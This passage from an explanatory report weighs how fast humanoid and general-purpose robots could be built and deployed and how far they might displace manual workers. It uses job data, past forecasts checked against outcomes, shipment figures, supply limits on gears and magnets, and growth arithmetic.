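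Some new work would still go to people. Customers may prefer a human waiter or nurse, and somebody has to answer for mistakes. A shortage of robots also protects workers. As long as there are far fewer robots than jobs they could do, owners will put them where they earn most and hire people for the rest. Past studies can't show how strong these protections would be, since no earlier robot could do so many kinds of work. Those studies are a better guide to the next few years, when most robots will still have one main job, than to a time when capable general-purpose robots are cheap and plentiful.

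### Which manual jobs are largest and most exposed

The numbers below are rounded from US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates for May 2024. The exposure ratings are rough judgements for the next few years, based on what robots could do in late 2026.

| Occupation | US jobs | What robots can do now | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.0 million | Some housework; no safe lifting or washing of people | Low |
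| Fast food and counter workers | 3.8 million | Single dishes and simple steps | Medium |
| Hand movers of freight and stock | 3.0 million | Unload boxes and carry totes | High |
| Stockers and order fillers | 2.8 million | Pick and stow most warehouse items | High in warehouses, lower in shops |
| Janitors and cleaners | 2.2 million | Clean floors; tidy rooms unreliably | Medium |
| Construction labourers | 1.1 million | Very little on a changing site | Low |

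The two most exposed groups together have nearly 6 million jobs, but many stockers work in supermarkets, where shoppers get in the way and shelves are less uniform than Amazon's. The largest occupation is among the safest for now, because a robot that helps a frail person out of bed has to be strong and extremely reliable.

Published rankings of jobs by exposure to robots can be misleading. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), Michael Webb compared the wording of robot patents with job descriptions. Forklift drivers, crane operators and janitors ranked near the top, which is plausible, but so did elevator installers. Patents often mention lifting things and moving between floors, but that is weak evidence that a robot could install an elevator in an old building.

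### Shortages and ageing

Robots don't displace anyone when they do work that employers can't find people to do. Del Rey has reported that some Amazon teams warned of running out of people to hire, partly because warehouse workers left or lost their jobs so quickly. An ageing population makes such shortages more common, because it has fewer people of working age and more who need care.

Japan has gone furthest in this direction. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) found that Japanese homes that adopted robots, such as sensors that monitor residents at night, had more employees and kept them longer. Staff could spend more time on personal care. Homes with more money or better managers may have been quicker to buy robots, which would explain some of the difference, but there is no sign that the robots displaced carers.

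Labour shortages also make companies buy robots sooner. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing accounted for about 35 percent of the variation between countries in robot adoption. Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are ageing quickly, use robots heavily. Displacement may therefore be mildest, at least at first, in the countries that adopt robots fastest.

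A robot that fills a vacancy can still hurt workers. When an employer can't find enough people, it usually has to offer better pay or conditions, and a robot reduces that pressure. A care worker or stocker might keep their job but miss the pay rise that a shortage would have brought.

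## Forecasts, and how fast robots could be built

Robots can't fill vacancies or replace workers until factories build them. Factories worldwide will probably ship a little over 50,000 humanoids in 2026, fewer than one for every hundred Americans who move freight or fill shelves for a living. Forecasts for ten years from now range from around ten million humanoids to a billion. Many of the forecasters sell robots, the chips inside them or advice to investors, so their earlier forecasts are worth checking against what happened.

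### Forecasts that have come due

Elon Musk's forecasts for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, come from Morris (2024) and Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports the claim by Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and Fortune (2026) gives the bank Morgan Stanley's forecast for China. The laundry forecast comes from Katja Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) published its own forecast.

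| Made | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers: a machine will fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022 | Too early; robots are still slower |
| April 2024 | Musk: Optimus will work in Tesla's factories by the end of the year and reach other companies in 2025 | Tesla now expects outside deliveries in late 2027 |
| June 2024 | Musk: a thousand or more Optimus robots will work in Tesla's factories by 2025 | None in significant use by January 2026 |
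| January 2025 | Musk: Tesla will build about 10,000 in 2025, and several thousand will do useful work | A few hundred at most |
| January 2026 | Huang: humanoids will match human ability this year | Almost certainly wrong |
| 2026 | Morgan Stanley: China will sell about 28,000 humanoids this year | Too low; probably passed by September |
| August 2026 | Counterpoint Research: over 50,000 shipped worldwide this year | On course, with over 38,000 in nine months |

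In April 2024, Musk's date for deliveries outside Tesla was at most 20 months away. In October 2026, 30 months later, it was still about 14 months away, only six months closer. At that rate, deliveries would be nearly six years away. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Tesla has now started production, but the past delays are a good reason to doubt the new date.

Tesla has come closer to meeting its deadlines for manufacturing than for new technology. It aimed to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017 (Fortune, 2026) and got there about six months late. Musk's forecasts for driverless cars were wrong by years. Optimus needs both a new factory and new technology, and the technology is more likely to cause further delay.

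Huang's forecast doesn't expire for a few weeks, but a robot that fails 44 percent of the time at tidying toys, folding towels and making beds doesn't have human ability. Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, so Huang gains when customers and investors expect rapid progress.

Sales forecasts have been much more accurate, and some were too low. In *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, Counterpoint Research predicted that total humanoid installations would exceed 100,000 by 2027. If the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, the total for 2025 and 2026 alone will be about 70,000, so the industry should pass 100,000 well before the end of 2027. But forecasters overestimated how soon most humanoids would do manual work. Counterpoint expected logistics, manufacturing and carmaking to take 72 percent of the robots installed in 2027, while factories and warehouses took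 only 18 percent in the first half of 2026.

### Forecasts for 2030 and later

To make the long-range forecasts easier to compare, the last column shows how fast yearly output would have to grow from 50,000 robots in 2026 to meet each one. It ignores robots that wear out.

| Forecast | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|
| 500,000 shipped a year by 2030 | 78% |
| 2.6 million shipped a year by 2035 | 55% |
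| Nearly 1 billion in use by 2050 | 44% |
| A billion within a decade, producing more than all of humanity | 156% |

The 2030 figure appears in TechNode (2026). The 2035 figure comes from the research firm Omdia and appears in China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Morgan Stanley made the 2050 forecast. *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the last forecast to Musk, who has an especially large stake because he expects Optimus eventually to bring in about 80 percent of Tesla's revenue.

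Banks also forecast the market's value. Barclays expects $200 billion by 2035 and Morgan Stanley expects $5 trillion by 2050, according to CNN's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026). RBC Capital Markets expects $9 trillion by 2050, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026). Spread over a billion robots, Morgan Stanley's $5 trillion comes to $5,000 per robot a year, including spare parts and repairs. Its forecast therefore implies machines far cheaper than the $110,000 a year that Agility plans to charge for Digit.

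Surveys of AI researchers aren't meant to sell anything, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that they would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Most of these researchers also don't work on robots.

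The best-known question about general AI on the forecasting platform Metaculus is when a system will be able to assemble a model car and pass a long conversational test, among other things. The predicted date is for the whole set of abilities, so it can't be read as a forecast for robots.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that video can teach robots dexterity, has scored his own predictions every January since 2018. He recently retired the long tables he used for this, as explained in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, but will still review a few technologies each year. In 2025 he predicted in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that robot hands in real use would remain far worse than human ones beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to stay too dangerous for close contact with people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical system.

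Both predictions are holding so far, though they have ten years to go. Brooks also has a stake in the outcome, as a founder of Robust.ai, which makes wheeled warehouse robots. And someone who predicts that something won't happen is usually right for a long time, even if it eventually does. One of his 2018 predictions is more informative because it gave a starting date. He predicted that a laboratory robot able to get around almost any American home would arrive no earlier than 2026. Figure sent its humanoids into 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026, so his date was not far off.

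Jonathan Hurst of Agility expects robots to need another ten years before they do useful work in homes. His company sells humanoids to warehouses, so he has reason to want customers to look there first. But his estimate is longer than the usual sales pitch, and a shorter one would help Agility raise money.

### Who buys humanoids

Customers received more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). That brought the total for the first nine months of the year to over 38,000, compared with about 16,000 in all of 2025.

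Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research reported more than 22,000 worldwide and Smart Analytics Global reported 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Firms may disagree about whether small or wheeled robots count as humanoids. All the counts show that shipments have grown severalfold in a year and that nearly all the robots come from China.

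Counterpoint Research's breakdown by use is more important for displacement:

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research and recording training data | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Serving and guiding the public | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Only about 4,000 of the robots went to factories and warehouses, where some are being tested. TechNode's breakdown is much more favourable, with industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent. The two breakdowns may not conflict, because "commercial" could include robots that companies rent out to dance at events, which is a large business in China.

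The biggest makers can build robots in volume. AgiBot, the market leader, had made 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its Chinese rival Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of the year. Companies can evidently profit from humanoids that do little manual work, but only a limited number of theme parks and laboratories want one.

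### Tesla's production line and the scarcest parts

Tesla plans to build far more robots than anyone has so far. Lambert reports that the company has installed most of a line with a capacity of a million robots a year in Fremont, California, where it used to make the Model S and Model X. The line should eventually turn out 20,000 robots a week, so two and a half weeks of production would match the world's output in 2026. Tesla is also preparing a line in Texas with an eventual target of 10 million a year, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026).

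Tesla hasn't disclosed how many robots it has made. In October Musk said it would take at least another year to reach 20,000 a week, and that nobody should expect large sales in 2027. At the shareholders' meeting in December, he said he expected Tesla to be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla also wants to keep the first 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and record training data, so these would raise the production figures without displacing any workers.

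Each Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and output can rise only as fast as the supply of the scarcest one. Carmakers can buy many of their parts from existing suppliers, but Tesla has to design most of the parts for Optimus from scratch.

The supply of gears could delay humanoid robots. An electric motor spins fast with little force, but a robot's elbow has to move slowly with a lot of force, so many robots use a harmonic reducer, a compact and very precise gear, to convert one into the other. According to 量子位, a million Optimus robots would need 14 million of these gears, about six times the world's present output. That implies an output of about 2.3 million a year, enough for only 167,000 Optimus robots even if makers of industrial arms bought none. If humanoid production doubled every year, it would pass 167,000 robots a year in 2028. Suppliers can build more factories, and many smaller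 humanoids use simpler gears, so the gear supply is more a cause of delay than a permanent limit.

Hands are harder to scale up because Tesla hasn't settled on a design for them. Musk says the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does. A company that builds a factory for one design of hand may have to rebuild the factory when the design changes.

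Magnets are scarce for political reasons. Robot motors use strong magnets that contain rare earth metals, and China makes about 90 percent of these magnets. In April 2025 Musk said that Chinese export controls on magnets had affected Optimus. If each robot used 3 kg of magnets, a million robots would need 3,000 tonnes, or little more than 1 percent of the roughly 250,000 tonnes the world makes each year. A hundred million robots would need more than a year's output.

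Batteries are much less of a problem. A humanoid's battery holds a little over 2 kilowatt-hours, about a thirtieth as much as an electric car's. Even 50 million robots a year would need about a tenth of the batteries the world already makes.

### From 50,000 robots to 100 million

If output grows by the same factor g each year, the total number built after n years is

T = S × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

where S is the number built in the first year. With S at 50,000 in 2026 and output doubling every year, the total by the end of 2036 is 50,000 × (2¹¹ − 1), or about 102 million. If output triples every year, the total passes 100 million in 2033.

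| Yearly growth | Output in 2030 | Total built by end of 2030 | Total passes 100 million in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250,000 | 660,000 | 2043 |
| 63% | 350,000 | 830,000 | 2040 |
| 100% (doubling) | 800,000 | 1.6 million | 2036 |
| 200% (tripling) | 4.1 million | 6.1 million | 2033 |

These totals include robots that will have worn out. This makes little difference when growth is this fast, because most robots are new at any given time. If output doubles every year, 97 percent of all the robots built by the end of 2036 will be less than five years old.

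Shipments roughly tripled in 2026, but other products show how hard it is to keep up such growth.

| Product | Early output or sales | Later output or sales | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars made in the United States | 4,200 in 1900 | 181,000 in 1910 | 46% |
| Smartphones | 122 million in 2007 | 970 million in 2013 | 41% |
| Electric cars | 50,000 in 2011 | 6.6 million in 2021 | 63% |

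Electric cars are the best comparison, because they started from the same number and also needed new factories and suppliers. They also had strong government support, as humanoids do in China. If robots followed the same path, factories would build about 17 million by the end of 2036. Smartphones already had a large market in 2007, so their slower percentage growth is a weaker guide to how a new product would grow.

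Even 100 million robots would be few compared with the number of manual workers. About 3.6 billion people have jobs worldwide. If half of them do mainly manual work, which is a rough guess, there are about 1.8 billion manual workers. A robot working 6,000 hours a year at a third of human speed does about one person's work, so 100 million robots would do the work of 5 or 6 percent of them. If only 18 percent of the robots worked in factories and warehouses, as in early 2026, and the rest were used for dancing or recording data, the figure would be about 1 percent.

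The effect could be much larger in one country or occupation. Owners will put robots first where wages are high, and 5 million working robots would nearly match all the people who move freight and stock shelves in the United States. On the doubling path, factories would have built that many by 2032.

The starting number is also uncertain. If we count only robots for factories and warehouses, output in 2026 is about 9,000, and yearly doubling takes until 2039 to pass 100 million. But a general-purpose robot doesn't need a human shape. China made 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the German research institute MERICS, and Physical Intelligence has shown that a learned policy can fold shirts with ordinary industrial arms. If better software made such arms general-purpose, production could start from more than ten times as many machines, and yearly doubling would reach 100 million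 in 2033.

### Car factories and robots that build robots

The main argument for faster growth is that industry already makes complicated machines in enormous numbers. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, makes this case in *How quickly could robots scale up?* Carmakers produce more than 90 million vehicles a year. At 1.5 tonnes each, these weigh about as much as 2 billion robots the size of Digit. Converting a twentieth of that capacity could in principle yield 100 million robots a year.

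Comparing cars and robots by weight makes converting car factories to build robots look easier than it is, because much of a robot is motors, gears and wiring rather than the pressed steel that makes up much of a car. Tesla announced the conversion at Fremont early in 2026 and doesn't expect full output before late 2027. Reaching a million robots a year in two years would still be quick.

The Second World War shows roughly how fast production can grow when money and demand are almost unlimited. American factories, including converted car plants, raised aircraft production from about 13,000 in 1940 to 86,000 in 1943, nearly doubling it every year. In 1944 it grew by only 12 percent. Doubling robot production every year for ten years would therefore mean sustaining the wartime pace for about three times as long. This may be easier with robots, which are far smaller than bombers and start from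 a tiny share of industry.

Robots could also help build more robots. Tesla and Figure plan to use them on their production lines. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argue that once AI can do all the thinking, fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with existing physical technology, and more often later.

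A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours of work to make a robot and all its parts. A robot that does 2,000 human-equivalent hours a year could then supply the labour for two more, so the number of robots could triple every year. But the 1,000 hours have to include mining the metal, making the machine tools and building the factory. Robots would have to be able to do all of this work, and today's robots can't reliably plug in a cable.

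Labour isn't the main limit in the next few years either. Building a million robots a year, at 1,000 hours of labour each, would take about 500,000 full-time workers, and companies can hire that many. Robots that build more robots would matter far more at 50 million a year, which would otherwise take 25 million workers. So they are a better reason to expect rapid growth in the late 2030s than before 2030, unless AI research speeds up robotics dramatically first.

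### Demand, money and repairs

The number of robots built will depend on demand as well as factory capacity. Demand for humanoids is already below the industry's capacity, according to analysts cited in the news summary puresource-news, and many orders in China come from state-owned companies. The Chinese government warned in 2025 of a possible bubble. GXO's humanoid pilots had yet to earn a return by August.

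Giving robots a human shape may also be a mistake. RJ Scaringe, chief executive of the carmaker Rivian, told CNN that humans evolved their form for reasons that have nothing to do with manufacturing. He isn't neutral, because he chairs Mind Robotics, which makes a rival kind of factory robot. If he is right, sales of humanoids could stall while sales of other general-purpose robots keep growing.

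Cost would seriously limit production at today's prices, but not at those Musk promises. On the doubling path, factories would build about 51 million robots in 2036. At $20,000 each, they would cost about $1 trillion, less than half of what the world spends on new cars. At $130,000 each, they would cost nearly $7 trillion, which buyers would be unlikely to pay unless the robots replaced a lot of expensive labour.

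Robots also need people to maintain them. Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport has about 16 technicians for every 100 robots. At that ratio, 100 million robots would need 16 million technicians. Better designs should need fewer repairs, and robots may eventually repair one another, but companies can't train technicians as quickly as they can copy software. Safety rules could also slow sales, since ISO was still drafting its standard for robots that must balance to stay upright.

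Reliability affects all of these limits. A robot that works for years without much help attracts buyers, justifies loans for new factories and needs fewer technicians. If robots reach that standard in warehouses by about 2028, output could plausibly double every year into the early 2030s. Otherwise, the present boom will probably slow once theme parks, laboratories and data centres for robot training have the machines they want. Musk says Tesla still has to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month.
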